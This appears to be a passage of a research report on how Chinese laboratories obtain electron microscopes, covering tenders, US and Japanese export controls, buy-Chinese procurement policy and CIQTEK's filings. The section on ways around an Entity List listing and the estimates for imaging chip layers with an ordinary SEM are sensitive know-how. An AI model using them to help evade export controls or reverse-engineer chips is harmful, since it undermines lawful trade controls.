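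Institutes also publish summaries of how much they share their equipment. The Academy's nanotechnology institute in Suzhou (中国科学院苏州纳米技术与纳米仿生研究所) reports on a facility whose 53 instruments cost 257 million yuan. The average of 4.85 million yuan each is high even compared with the SEM tenders. The facility makes and tests materials under vacuum, so only some of the instruments can be microscopes.

In one year, 120 outside organisations, 40 of them companies, used the Suzhou facility and paid a total of 5.4 million yuan, or about 45,000 yuan each on average. Chinese companies can therefore use advanced instruments without owning them, and many more organisations have access to these instruments than own them. Anyone wanting to examine a foreign AI chip could book time at a shared centre for a tiny fraction of the price of a microscope. A laboratory doing secret work would probably prefer its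 own machine, but it could try out a method on a shared one before buying.

### Tools that are listed but not working

An instrument can stay on an institution's equipment register long after it has stopped working well. In 2025 Guangzhou University drafted a contract to repair the TEM at its testing centre, allowing up to 60 days for the work. The draft leaves the parts and price blank, so the seriousness of the fault is unclear. The university's equipment list would have looked the same before the fault, during the repair and afterwards.

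The Suzhou institute reports much better figures. Its instruments were out of order for 9.8 days in the year, or 2.7% of the time. Its sharing rate was 48.9%, which presumably measures the share of the instruments' working time that went to other users. The institute's own scientists need the instruments too, so they were not necessarily idle the rest of the time. Institutes fill in these forms themselves and have an incentive to report that expensive equipment is reliable and popular. A well-funded national institute probably also maintains its machines better than an ordinary university does.

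Keeping imported machines working depends partly on their makers. *国产200kV透射电镜实现量产交付* (吴, 2026), published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, reports that Chinese TEM users have long relied heavily on foreign companies for microscopes, key parts and repairs. In Henan Polytechnic's contract, the Guangdong importer promises to have a technician on site within two hours and to inspect the microscope four times a year. If the technician lacks a part, however, the importer has to order it from the manufacturer. The importer also agreed to supply at least one spare emitter for the electron gun. After an export ban, the university could use that spare once and would then need another source.

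### Factories, military buyers and secret work

The largest gap in this evidence is purchases by private chip factories. Industrial companies account for 19.2% of the spending in Guanyan's count, which includes only companies whose awards were published. A factory that buys directly from Hitachi or Thermo Fisher appears in the customs total but not in the tender count. This can explain why the trade figures suggested that chip factories buy a good part of China's imported microscopes, while the tender figures suggest that universities buy most of them. It also means that the universities' 58.6% is too high as a share of everything China buys.

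Military buyers have their own procurement system and can keep a purchase secret. Some civilian awards also never appear online, or disappear later. An institution under US export restrictions has an extra reason to keep its name out of the records, and it could do so by buying through an intermediary. Henan Polytechnic bought through one, though probably for ordinary reasons.

On the form that the Suzhou institute filled in, institutes are supposed to list the projects that their instruments support, but to leave out secret matters or remove the secret details first. A public register could therefore list a microscope's model and owner without showing that anyone had used it to study a controlled chip. The laboratories most likely to attempt this kind of tampering are also the least likely to appear in tenders or registers, so their absence is very weak evidence that they lack the tools.

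## Legal and procurement records: how restricted institutions obtain instruments

Governments publish the names of the organisations they restrict, so legal records can identify laboratories missing from tenders and equipment registers. The main US record is the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to the organisations on it. The United States added the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), in Hefei, in May 2024. By the end of that year, the university was running a FIB-SEM from CIQTEK, a Chinese manufacturer in the same city.

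### What an Entity List entry does

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, listed USTC in *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), a rule that covers 37 Chinese organisations. The listing took effect on May 9, 2024. Anyone sending these organisations an item covered by US export regulations needs a licence, and the Bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

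The requirement covers all such items, including software and ordinary spare parts that a seller could ship to most Chinese universities without a licence. A listed laboratory may therefore have trouble buying a new American microscope or repairing one it already owns.

The rules are less clear for microscopes from other countries, because US export regulations also cover some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Whether they cover a microscope that Thermo Fisher builds in Brno depends on what is in it. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, 2024) describes how the Bureau widened these rules in December 2024. The Bureau added another 140 organisations to the list and created a "Footnote 5" designation, which brings more foreign-made equipment under US control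 when the buyer's entry carries it. USTC's entry in the May 2024 rule has no footnote.

A listed laboratory keeps its existing instruments and can still buy from Chinese companies. The controls generally exempt fundamental research partnerships, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science-policy news service. Goods already in transit on May 9 could continue to their destination without a new licence until June 10.

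### Which laboratories are on the list

The Bureau listed USTC for acquiring American goods to advance China's quantum technology, and cited the university's part in the country's nuclear programme. The entry covers the whole university, so a materials laboratory there faces the same restrictions as a quantum physics group, even though microscopes had no role in the decision.

The same rule lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics in Beijing, which has a long record in TEM research, and its Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology, which works on chip materials. It also lists several institutes of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned company that does a lot of military work. Of these, CETC's institutes seem most like the sort of laboratory that might examine a foreign AI chip. The rule contains no information about which microscopes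 any of them own. The United States had already listed Harbin Institute of Technology, another university strong in materials science, in 2020.

The May 2024 rule names only four of the Academy's units. The Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics and the nanotechnology institute in Suzhou are not among them. George Mason University's *Additional Restrictions Placed on Universities in China*, a notice to its staff, warns that the national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou is on the list and has ties to Sun Yat-sen University. The centre's listing doesn't automatically restrict sales to the university.

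### The controls on SEMs for imaging chips

Japan and the United States also restrict exports of one type of specialised SEM to China, whoever the buyer is. The US control dates from September 6, 2024, and Japan's from two days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) explains that engineers can use this type of microscope to reverse-engineer a chip's design. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau to send one to China, and the Bureau again applies a presumption of denial.

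The Japanese control covers an SEM only if it is designed for imaging chips and meets seven conditions, according to briefing slides from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The stage must be accurate to better than 30 nanometres. The machine must be able to measure the stage's position with a laser interferometer, calibrate positions within the image using similar laser measurements, and take and store images of more than 200 million pixels. Neighbouring images must overlap by less than 5% when the machine takes them and by less than 50 nanometres when it joins them. The accelerating voltage must be above 21 kilovolts. *Classification Details*, an online copy of the US control list, gives the same thresholds for stage accuracy, image size and the 5% overlap.

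A machine like this takes many images of a chip layer and joins them into one picture. At 5 nanometres per pixel, a 200-million-pixel image covers about 5,000 square micrometres. A large AI chip measures about 800 square millimetres, so a single layer would take about 160,000 images. If the stage were slightly off each time, the wires in the combined picture wouldn't line up.

Both governments also control software that aligns such images and converts them into a layout file or a list of the circuit's connections. A tamperer would lack the design drawings, but could use the controlled microscope and software to make them.

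For most Chinese buyers, though, the two controls changed little. They don't cover TEMs, and Henan Polytechnic University signed its contract for a Thermo Fisher TEM more than a year after they took effect. They cover a FIB-SEM or general-purpose SEM only if it meets every condition. Japan also exempts SEMs that load wafers from the standard carriers used in chip factories, so most CD-SEMs should be exempt.

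A laboratory could also do some of the same work slowly on an ordinary SEM. If it captured one 25-megapixel image a minute, it would need about 1.3 million images and nearly two and a half years to photograph a whole layer of the AI chip. If it knew that the circuit it wanted lay within one square millimetre, it would need only 1,600 images, or about 27 hours per layer. These estimates leave out the work of removing each layer and correcting for the SEM's less accurate stage. Even so, the controls probably do more to prevent someone from copying an entire chip than from studying one small part of it.

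### Changes since September 2024

Both SEM controls have lasted. The Bureau's December 2024 correction to its rule left the SEM entry unchanged, and *Japan*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures, still listed Japan's licensing requirement as in force in March 2026. Japan has meanwhile added more measures.

| In force from | Japanese measure | Main effect in China |
|---|---|---|
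| December 30, 2024 | Companies must report planned transfers of SEM and TEM technology | Harder for Chinese manufacturers to acquire Japanese designs and methods |
| February 5, 2025 | Longer list of foreign organisations that need extra export checks | More checks on sales to named buyers |
| May 28, 2025 | Licences for advanced wafer-inspection machines | Harder for chip factories to find defects during production |

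The reporting requirement is much broader than the SEM control because it covers the technology for designing or making any SEM or TEM. Under METI's notice, last amended in January 2026, a company must report before it signs a contract to transfer such technology to most countries, including China. It would apply, for example, if a Japanese microscope maker hired a Chinese factory to build its machines. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2024) explains that officials then discuss the transfer with the company and can require it to apply for a licence if they still have concerns. According to a METI summary from November 2025, the aim is to manage transfers properly, not to stop them. The requirement does not affect a Chinese university that buys a finished Japanese microscope.

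The inspection machines in the last row scan 300-millimetre wafers for defects of 21 nanometres or smaller. According to METI's briefing on the change, they include some electron-beam machines, such as those with a resolution of 1.65 nanometres or better. Losing access to them could limit a factory's yield, but they would be little use for opening a packaged AI chip.

### Ways around a listing

A listed laboratory can get access to a microscope in several ways, some legal and some illegal. USTC's purchase from CIQTEK is a documented example of one. For most of the others, the rules and ordinary purchases show what a laboratory could do, but not how often laboratories do it.

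The simplest option for a restricted institution is to keep using the instruments it already has. Before May 2024, USTC and the Institute of Physics could buy most American microscopes without a special licence, and a machine from 2019 may well run into the 2030s. But they can no longer count on American parts and software for these machines. How much this hurts them depends on how many spare parts they bought in advance and whether a Chinese firm can make the rest.

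Restricted institutions can also buy from other countries. Japan is already one of China's main suppliers, and a Japanese machine with little American content may need no US licence. Japan keeps its own list of organisations, but being listed means extra checks on sales rather than a ban. The list had about 110 Chinese entries after the February 2025 update, according to TechPowerUp's *Japan Will Tighten Control of Computer Chips and Quantum Tech Exports* (2025). By comparison, the two US rules of May and December 2024 alone added 177 organisations to the Entity List.

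A licensed American sale to an organisation like USTC is legally possible, but the presumption of denial makes it unlikely. If the Bureau did grant a licence, neither side would have much reason to publicise it.

Buying through a distributor can hide the buyer, because the shipping record may name only the trading company, even in a legitimate purchase like Henan Polytechnic's. A listed laboratory could buy the same way, but this would be illegal without a licence, because the US licence requirement applies whenever a listed organisation is a party to the deal. The purchase would also be harder to conceal than a smuggled box of chips, because a TEM needs a specially prepared room and regular service visits. A manufacturer that sends its own engineers to install a TEM will usually find out where it is.

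A restricted institution could also buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the Bureau extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed organisations. That November it suspended the extension for a year, so it was due to return in November 2026. The extension would do little to stop one public institute from buying for another, since neither owns the other.

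US regulations also cover second-hand sales inside China. A university would need a licence to sell an American microscope to USTC, but customs officers wouldn't see the machine because it wouldn't cross a border. METI's 2024 slides describe a way to address the same problem with machine tools (computer-controlled machines that cut metal parts). If motion sensors detect that the owner has moved the machine, it stops working until the original seller supplies a password. METI doesn't propose this for microscopes, though it could work for them too.

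Finally, staff from a listed institute could book time on a microscope at an unlisted one. In a single year, 120 outside organisations booked time at the Suzhou facility. The microscope stays with its owner, so the manufacturer may not know who is using it. Unlisted organisations can also book time at listed institutions, which run shared facilities of their own.

### USTC's Chinese FIB-SEM

USTC put its CIQTEK FIB-SEM in one of these shared facilities, the Engineering and Materials Science Experimental Center. CIQTEK (2025) describes the centre as one of six experimental platforms open to the university's departments, and says it also connects researchers with industry. The university uses the FIB-SEM to cut and image materials, and to watch how they change under realistic conditions. CIQTEK doesn't mention any chip work.

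Ming Gong, the centre's deputy director, says the centre chose the machine for its stability, precision and long-term technical support, and that its main specifications match those of the world's leading systems. Yu Bai, an engineer there, reports that it has run reliably under heavy use. When one project went beyond the machine's normal functions, CIQTEK sent engineers and quickly wrote a custom software upgrade. All this comes from the seller's own publicity, so it is weak evidence of the machine's quality, though better evidence that the machine exists and that the university uses it.

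It is unclear whether USTC bought its FIB-SEM from CIQTEK because of the Entity List. A listed university could no longer expect long-term support from an American supplier, and it has little reason to worry about export licences when the manufacturer is in the same city. But CIQTEK doesn't give the listing as a reason, and USTC may have ordered the machine before it was listed in May 2024, for ordinary reasons such as price or convenience. By December 30, 2025 the machine had been in daily use for more than a year, so it must have been running within about eight months of the listing, and such instruments can take months to deliver.

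The purchase shows that a listed university can get a new FIB-SEM without a foreign supplier. CIQTEK's announcement ends with an advertisement for its DB550 model, which has a gallium ion beam, a gas injection system for depositing material and a small manipulator for lifting out samples. If USTC has this model, it has the basic equipment for preparing TEM slices and attempting circuit edits, though the machine may not be precise enough for a recent AI chip.

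### Do the controls hurt, or do they help Chinese manufacturers?

Two days after the listing took effect, Sun (2024) reported in the business publication TMTPost that quantum technology professionals in China expected it to significantly affect USTC's research and its purchases of scientific components. Their concern is plausible because the listing covers all items under US export rules, but it was a forecast and wasn't specifically about microscopes.

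Investors have focused more on the benefit to Chinese manufacturers. 中财网's *国仪公司-U电镜放量+出口管制加码 国产替代加速兑现* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, summarises a broker's argument that the Japanese and US SEM controls have made customers more eager to replace imports. CIQTEK's revenue rose 53% in the first nine months of 2026, to 404 million yuan, and its electron microscope revenue had roughly tripled in three years. The broker was recommending CIQTEK's shares, so it had an interest in emphasising the company's growth.

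The sales figures fit this argument but don't prove it. The three years of growth began before the SEM controls, and state buyers had other reasons to choose Chinese products, including official purchasing preferences. The controls are also too narrow to have forced many customers to switch. A university that wants a microscope to study wood and cement can still buy a Japanese one. If the controls have influenced such buyers, it is more likely through fear of wider bans.

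Tender records could provide a better test of whether being put on the Entity List causes universities to switch to Chinese brands. A researcher could compare the brands bought by listed universities with those bought by unlisted ones of similar size and wealth. If listing causes the switch, the listed universities should have moved to Chinese brands sooner, and the gap should have widened after each one was added to the list. If both groups moved at the same pace, purchasing preferences and better Chinese products would be the more likely explanation.

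The effect of the restrictions probably differs by instrument. A listed laboratory that wants an ordinary SEM or a general-purpose FIB-SEM can buy a Chinese one, so for these instruments the restrictions mostly help Chinese manufacturers. The restrictions do more harm where Chinese products are scarce, as with the better TEMs. A listed institute that needs one may have to buy from Japan or keep an old machine running. For a state laboratory that is already well equipped, the main effect is likely to be worse maintenance.

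### Why enforcement cases miss most of this

Court cases and penalty notices cover only the illegal purchases that investigators discover and can prove. American officials can trace a shipment as far as a Chinese importer, but they usually can't enter a Chinese laboratory to check whether the microscope is there. If the first owner later sells or lends it to a listed institute, the export papers will still look correct.

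Prosecutors also need evidence that somebody knew about the restriction and broke it anyway, which is hard to get when the messages and witnesses are in China. Cases can take years to become public, and the Bureau can close a minor one with a private warning letter.

Many ways around a listing are legal under US rules, such as continuing to use a microscope from 2019 or buying a FIB-SEM from CIQTEK, and would never lead to a case. A small number of prosecutions could therefore mean that the controls work, that evasion goes unnoticed, or that restricted laboratories seldom need to break the law. Manufacturers' service records would be much better evidence, since an engineer who repairs a TEM knows where it is and often who runs it, but manufacturers keep those records confidential.

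## Policy documents: the campaign for self-reliance in scientific instruments

Chinese laboratories buy Chinese microscopes partly because of foreign restrictions, but also because their government has told them since 2002 to prefer Chinese goods. Electron microscopes have been a named concern since 2018.

### The 2018 series

Between April and July 2018, Science and Technology Daily ran 35 articles on technologies for which China depended on other countries, according to The Register's *Revealed*. The United States had recently imposed sanctions on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, which made the danger of losing a foreign supplier clear. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the Chinese education ministry's summary of the series as *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021). The TEM is number 23 on the list and the SEM is number 35.

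The TEM article was mostly about biology, specifically cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers freeze proteins and image them to work out their structure. The newspaper reported that only three companies in the world made TEMs, none of them Chinese. When a part broke, users could find nobody in China to repair it and had to wait for a replacement by post. The SEM article did mention semiconductors, among several other uses. It put China's spending on SEMs at more than $100 million a year and the share of Chinese-made machines at 5% to 10%.

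In the late 1990s, just over half of China's electron microscopes were Chinese-made, but Chinese firms later lost most of the market. CSET draws two reasons for China's dependence on foreign suppliers from the series as a whole, and both probably apply to microscopes. Chinese buyers doubted the quality of Chinese products and chose foreign suppliers they trusted, and inventions from universities and institutes often never became products. Grants can help with the second problem by paying for development, but manufacturers also need customers, so the government has worked on both problems.

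### Grants for building instruments

A national grant programme for major scientific instruments started in 2016, before the newspaper series, and built on one from the 2011–2015 plan. Its 2018 call for projects, *“重大科学仪器设备开发”重点专项2018年度项目申报指南*, offered about 600 million yuan for 53 research topics. Companies were to lead the work, which covered every stage from testing a principle to user trials and industrial production. The programme called for "rugged and durable" instruments, which suggests that officials knew what users disliked about the existing ones.

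Another national programme, described in *“制造基础技术与关键部件”重点专项2018年度项目申报指南*, had about 600 million yuan for at least 43 projects in 2018. This money covered bearings, gears, hydraulic parts and sensors as well as high-end instruments. For some projects, applicants had to at least match the state funding with money from other sources.

The instrument programme's funding averaged about 11 million yuan per topic, roughly the price of one imported 200-kilovolt TEM. The two programmes together offered less than a quarter of the $812 million that China spent in 2018 on imports under the customs code for electron microscopes, and most of the programmes' money must have gone to products other than electron microscopes. Grants of this size could pay for a prototype or a better electron gun, but hardly for a factory and a national repair service.

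Provinces have their own programmes. Ma (2026), in *国产120kV冷冻透射电子显微镜发布*, reports for the state news agency Xinhua that Bioland Laboratory launched a cryo-electron microscope on November 21, 2026, after a five-year project. Guangdong's research programme for key fields, which has a section for precision instruments, supported the work, but Ma doesn't give the size of the grant. The microscope runs at 120 kilovolts and is meant mainly for proteins, viruses and routine materials research, so it addresses the complaint in the 2018 article more directly than the needs of a chip factory.

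In October 2025 the team began working with a listed company in the China Iron and Steel Research Institute Group. Global Times' *China unveils homegrown 120kV cryo-electron microscope built on HarmonyOS, breaking foreign monopoly* (2026) reports that Xu Tao, Bioland's director, believes basic research, core parts, engineering and sales have to form a complete chain. A grant document shows that the government wanted an instrument and set aside money for it. The launch adds good evidence that the instrument exists, but not that a laboratory can buy one and keep it running for ten years.

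### Permission to buy an import

The Government Procurement Law of 2002 requires public bodies to buy Chinese goods unless suitable ones are unavailable in China or cannot be obtained on reasonable terms. It also exempts goods used abroad and cases covered by other laws. The European Commission's *Factual findings of the IPI investigation on the procurement market* (2025) describes the approval procedure that China added in 2007. A public body that wants an imported product must apply for approval, and reviewers check whether a Chinese product would do. The contract must include a clause on protecting China's national interests, which the buyer can use to end the contract. Buyers may also favour foreign suppliers that have transferred technology to Chinese companies.

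The Chinese Academy of Sciences has a review panel for spectrometers and electron microscopes, including SEMs, TEMs and ion-beam machines. The Academy's instructions for its 2026 review exempt purchases below 1 million yuan if the product is not in the government's central purchasing catalogue. Nearly all TEMs and FIB-SEMs, and most SEMs in public tenders, cost far more than that.

An applicant has to choose one of three descriptions of the Chinese alternatives:

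| Applicant's description | What the applicant must provide |
|---|---|
| Nobody in China makes or sells such a product | No comparison of specifications |
| Chinese products cannot meet the need at all | A comparison of up to three specifications |
| Chinese products meet only the basic need | The same comparison, plus a planned mix of imported and Chinese products |

Under the last row of the table, a laboratory that admits a Chinese microscope would be just about adequate has to plan to buy some Chinese products, even though it has told the reviewers that imports are better. This gives the laboratory a reason to describe the Chinese products as useless.

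The instructions also tell applicants to leave out any specification that Chinese products can match, in case it affects the experts' judgement. The experts may know the market well enough to notice the omission, but an approval is still weak evidence that Chinese microscopes are inadequate, because the application is designed to list only the specifications they cannot match.

Some earlier claims of this kind seem too favourable to imports. In December 2019 Guangzhou University's procurement office posted a list of products with notes on whether Chinese versions were good enough. It rated Chinese X-ray analysers for SEMs and TEMs as inadequate, which is believable, but it gave the same rating to Chinese cable strippers, which is harder to believe.

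### The unpublished quotas of 2021

The government tightened these rules in 2021 without announcing it. On May 14 the finance and industry ministries issued Document 551, a 70-page catalogue that sets minimum shares of Chinese goods for 315 products, at four levels from 25% to 100%. Reuters' *China quietly sets new ‘buy Chinese’ targets for state companies* (2021) revealed the document that August. According to Nikkei's *Beijing quietly pushes localities to buy Chinese in high tech*, it is unclear whether the percentages refer to the number of items or their value.

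Document 551 is mainly about medical equipment. The European Commission counts 178 medical devices among the 315 products, 137 of them with a quota of 100%. City A.M.'s *China sets ‘buy Chinese’ targets for state companies against US trade deal* reports that the document also covers testing machinery and optical instruments. Electron microscopes could fit under either heading, but it is unclear whether the document includes them. It may well still apply, since Global Trade Alert records no withdrawal date.

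Henan Polytechnic University bought a Thermo Fisher TEM in November 2025, so there was no complete ban on imported TEMs. The purchase is consistent with either a quota below 100% or no quota.

### Renewal money and tax relief

Other policies gave institutions more money for equipment. In September 2022 China's central bank made 200 billion yuan available for low-interest loans for equipment, and universities were among the eligible borrowers. A State Council plan of March 2024 aimed to raise equipment investment in industry, education, health care and several other fields by at least 25% between 2023 and 2027. The money could be spent on anything from machine tools to hospital scanners, so the totals don't show how much went to microscopes.

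Such funding doesn't automatically favour Chinese makers. Under the Academy's instructions, an applicant for imports can name a programme for repairs and equipment purchases as the budget. If the reviewers agree, a laboratory can use this money to replace an old foreign microscope with a new foreign one.

In 2021, the year of Document 551, the finance ministry also made it cheaper for scientists to import instruments that Chinese firms couldn't yet replace. The finance ministry and the customs and tax administrations (2021) listed research goods that institutes and schools could import tax-free from January 2021, under a policy for 2021 to 2025. The first category includes instruments for analysis and measurement. For electron microscopes, the benefit was probably relief from value-added tax, worth about 1.3 million yuan on a 10-million-yuan TEM.

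### The price preference from 2026

The newest measure favors Chinese products when they compete directly with imports for government contracts. The finance ministry published a draft on December 5, 2024, according to the European Chamber's *Statement on the Notice on Implementing Domestic Product Standards and Related Policies* (2025). The final rule, the State Council General Office's *关于在政府采购中实施本国产品标准及相关政策的通知* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. When comparing bids, the buyer deducts 20% from the price of each domestic product, but it still pays the full price if it buys one.

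If a university receives bids of 2.8 million yuan for an imported SEM and 3.4 million for a Chinese one, it treats the Chinese bid as 2.72 million, so the Chinese machine wins on price even though it costs 600,000 yuan more. A Chinese maker can charge up to 25% more than a foreign rival before it loses the price advantage.

Price, however, is usually only part of the score. If a tender awards 30 of its 100 points for price, in proportion to the lowest bid, the preference would put a Chinese microscope six points ahead of an imported one at the same price. An import with much better resolution could make that up on technical merit. Refusing permission to import is a far stronger measure, because it keeps the foreign machine out of the competition.

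For now, a product counts as domestic if a factory in China turns parts or materials into something new. Assembly can qualify, but packaging, labelling or painting a finished import does not. The finance ministry has five years to set minimum shares for Chinese components, product by product, and each new requirement will have a transition period of three to five years. Some may not take full effect until 2035. Until the minimum for microscopes applies, one assembled in China around a foreign electron gun gets the same deduction as one made entirely from Chinese parts.

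The later calculation could be much stricter because it will normally count the parts inside each main component. An imported emitter would then count as foreign even if a Chinese company had built the gun around it. The rules are looser for bids that combine several products. The whole bid gets the deduction if domestic products make up at least 80% of its cost, so a supplier could add some imported detectors to a Chinese SEM and still qualify.

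Foreign companies can qualify by manufacturing in China. The finance and industry ministries' guidance (2025) confirms that products made in China's bonded zones count as domestic. Thermo Fisher could presumably qualify for the deduction by moving final assembly from Brno to one of these zones. A Japanese company would first have to satisfy its own government's reporting rule. Shanghai's finance bureau (2026) states that a finished import never qualifies, and that the preference applies even in tenders closed to imports. The preference will matter more in those tenders once some microscopes made in China fail the component test.

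### Targets for 2030

China has set numerical targets for other equipment. The European Commission cites a technology roadmap under which Chinese products should make up 50% of county hospitals' purchases of high-end medical devices by 2020, 70% by 2025 and 95% by 2030. No comparable target for electron microscopes appears to be public. At a national conference on April 8, 2026, officials discussed procurement in the 2026–2030 plan period and called for progress on the domestic-product standards, according to gmt8press' *Further promote the construction of a unified national large market* (2026). That commits the government to the price preference, but not to a particular share of the microscope market.

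### Protection or ordinary industrial policy

Foreign companies object to the secrecy as well as the barriers. Nikkei reports that the Japanese Chamber of Commerce and Industry in China asked the government to clarify its purchasing criteria so that foreign businesses would not be shut out. Another foreign business group in Beijing worried that moving production to China could leak technology to competitors. The European Commission concluded that China's rules for medical devices give domestic products a general preference over imports.

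The Chinese government defends its preference for domestic goods by saying that other countries do the same. Huanqiu's *政府采购的“本国产品标准”来了* (2025) describes such preferences as common practice in major economies. In 2021, for example, the United States was planning to raise the domestic content required under its "Buy American" programme from 55% to 75%. The Chinese ministries also present the 2026 rule as a way to treat foreign-owned companies equally, and the rule forbids public buyers to discriminate by brand or ownership.

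This defence is reasonable for the 2026 rule, which is public and open to foreign-owned factories, but poor for Document 551, because suppliers cannot plan for a quota they aren't allowed to see. Neither side's argument shows whether the measures have produced better microscopes.

### Has the Chinese share risen?

Chinese makers' share of SEM purchases seems to have grown since 2018. Huiran puts the foreign share at 70% in 2026, which leaves 30% for Chinese makers, compared with 5% to 10% in the newspaper series. The table below combines these shares with Guanyan's figures, applying the 2026 share to 2025 tenders.

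| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMs bought | about 300 | 534 |
| Chinese share | 5–10% | about 30% |
| Chinese machines | 15–30 | about 160 |
| Foreign machines | 270–285 | about 374 |

On these numbers, Chinese makers sold at least five times as many SEMs in 2025 as in 2018 and accounted for most of the market's growth, but foreign makers also sold about a third more. The comparison depends on the two market shares being accurate, and the newspaper, like Huiran, had a reason to stress China's dependence on imports.

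Two dates are also too few to separate the effects of each policy, because the grants, Document 551, the renewal funding and the foreign export controls all came between them, and Chinese microscopes probably improved over the same period.

Early evidence on the preference comes from the market for chemical-analysis instruments. ybzhan's *Analysis of bidding and procurement data for chromatography and mass spectrometry instruments* found that imports still led public tenders for these instruments in the first three months of 2026, although Chinese makers had made some gains. Three months is a short time, and the microscope market may differ.

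There is little direct testimony from users who felt forced to accept a worse microscope. Staff at a public institute might be reluctant to criticize a national policy openly, so their silence is weak evidence that they were satisfied. The Academy's requirement for a mix of imported and Chinese products is better evidence of pressure, though it doesn't show how many laboratories ended up with a microscope that couldn't do the job.

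The procurement rules also do not apply to private chip factories, which can order a Hitachi SEM without a review panel's approval. If these factories start buying Chinese microscopes in large numbers, that will be stronger evidence of quality than sales to universities, though fear of losing foreign supplies could also explain the purchases.

Better evidence on public buyers may soon be available. Since January 2026, a supplier claiming the preference has had to declare that its product is domestic, and the buyer must publish the winner's declaration with the result. The standard form includes the factory's name and address. A researcher could use these declarations to count Chinese-made microscopes among the 2026 awards and compare them with the brands in earlier award notices. Foreign brands assembled in China would have to be counted separately, and a rush to buy imports before the rule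 took effect could make the change look larger than it was.

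## Company filings: who makes electron microscopes in China and what they sell

Until somebody counts those declarations, the best evidence of what Chinese makers sell is their disclosures to investors and stock exchanges. Directors are legally responsible for the accuracy of these disclosures, which makes them more reliable than launch announcements, though a company still chooses how to describe its technology and prospects. The fullest disclosures come from CIQTEK, which listed in Shanghai in August 2026 under the code 688828, and Bozhong Instrument, the TEM maker that Bozhong Precision stopped controlling at the end of 2025.

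### The makers and their products

Bozhong Precision told the stock exchange that only a few Chinese companies can develop and produce electron microscopes, that these companies started late, and that most of their products are scanning electron microscopes (SEMs).

| Maker | Main electron microscopes |
|---|---|
| CIQTEK, Hefei | SEMs from basic to field-emission models; FIB-SEMs; a 200-kilovolt TEM launched in October 2026 |
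| KYKY, Beijing | SEMs |
| Huiran Technology, Jiangsu | SEMs, including the field-emission F6000 |
| Bozhong Instrument, Suzhou | A 200-kilovolt TEM |
| Bioland Laboratory, Guangzhou | Two 120-kilovolt TEMs, one of them for frozen biological samples |

KYKY grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has made SEMs for decades. Yidon is a newer and smaller SEM maker. Several universities and materials companies use Huiran's F6000, according to the promotional article on China.com, and in August 2026 Jiangsu province gave the F6000 an award for locally developed equipment. The article gives no sales figures. The uses it lists for the F6000 include examining chip raw materials and finding faults in chip packages, but not finding faults in single transistors.

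### CIQTEK's revenue and losses

Researchers from a USTC laboratory founded CIQTEK in 2016 to sell quantum measuring instruments, so USTC's purchase of a CIQTEK FIB-SEM is a weaker endorsement than a purchase by an unconnected buyer would be.

Microscopes have since become the company's largest business, and brought in 56.29% of its revenue in 2025, according to 中财网. CIQTEK told visiting investors in September 2026 that microscope revenue had grown by an average of 78.07% a year between 2023 and 2025. Readers can calculate microscope revenue for 2023 and 2025 from these two percentages and the company's total revenue for 2025.

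| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue (million yuan) | 389.5 | 662.7 |
| Microscope revenue (million yuan) | about 118 | about 373 |
| Microscopes' share of revenue | about 30% | 56% |

Microscopes therefore accounted for more than nine-tenths of CIQTEK's growth over those two years. Its specialised quantum instruments business grew slowly.

CIQTEK still lost money in 2025, with a net loss of about 6 million yuan according to 中财网. The official notice of its prospectus gives a loss of 0.05 yuan per share, or 18 million to 20 million yuan in total. That stricter measure leaves out one-off gains, which at Chinese technology companies often include government grants. Either loss is small relative to the company's revenue. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products) rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to a broker's research that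 中财网 summarised in August 2026. The year 2025 was also the first in which its day-to-day operations brought in more cash than they used.

CIQTEK's revenue is very uneven over the year. Zhitongcaijing's *Guogi Company (688828.SH), which focuses on high-end scientific instrument research and development* (2026) puts it at 52.7 million yuan for January to March 2026, slightly less than a year earlier. By the end of September it had reached 404 million, up 53% on the same months of 2025. This implies that CIQTEK took about 263 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025 and nearly 400 million, or 60% of the year's total, in the last three. CIQTEK told the visiting investors that the timing depends partly on when customers have their rooms ready and accept the machines. Universities also tend to spend their budgets late in the year. If the last quarter of 2026 only matches that of 2025, revenue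 for the year will be about 800 million yuan.

CIQTEK's own order figure is consistent with this. At the end of 2025 it had more than 800 million yuan of orders "in hand and expected", according to 中财网's August summary. But the expected orders are not contracts, and the total covers the whole company, including its quantum computers.

CIQTEK's share sale raised 723 million yuan after costs, more than the roughly 600 million the national instrument programme offered in 2018 for all 53 of its research topics. The company plans to spend it on producing more scientific instruments, including microscopes, and on a network of centres where customers can try them. It now has enough money to develop a new model without waiting for a state grant.

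CIQTEK's share price is poor evidence of how good its microscopes are. The company sold its shares at 21.22 yuan, and by November a broker had set a target of 84.79 yuan, about four times that price. After its share price rose sharply in August, CIQTEK warned investors that only 6.5% of its shares could be freely traded.

### A comparison with the national market

Bozhong Precision put the Chinese electron microscope market at 6.149 billion yuan in 2024. CIQTEK's 373 million yuan in 2025 is 6.1% of that.

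The comparison needs three corrections. First, the two figures are a year apart. If the market grew by 7% in 2025, as the TEM market did the year before, CIQTEK's share falls to 5.7%. Second, CIQTEK told investors that foreign customers accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in 2025. Removing a tenth of its microscope revenue lowers the share further, to about 5.1%. Third, company revenue excludes value-added tax, which market estimates often include. Adding the tax then raises the share to about 5.8%.

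CIQTEK, China's largest SEM maker, therefore receives only about 6% of the country's spending on electron microscopes. Its share rises to about 8% if TEMs are excluded, which is a fairer test of its existing products because it sold no 200-kilovolt TEM in 2025. If foreign suppliers stopped selling to China, CIQTEK would have to grow many times over to replace them. It declined to tell the visiting investors its production capacity.

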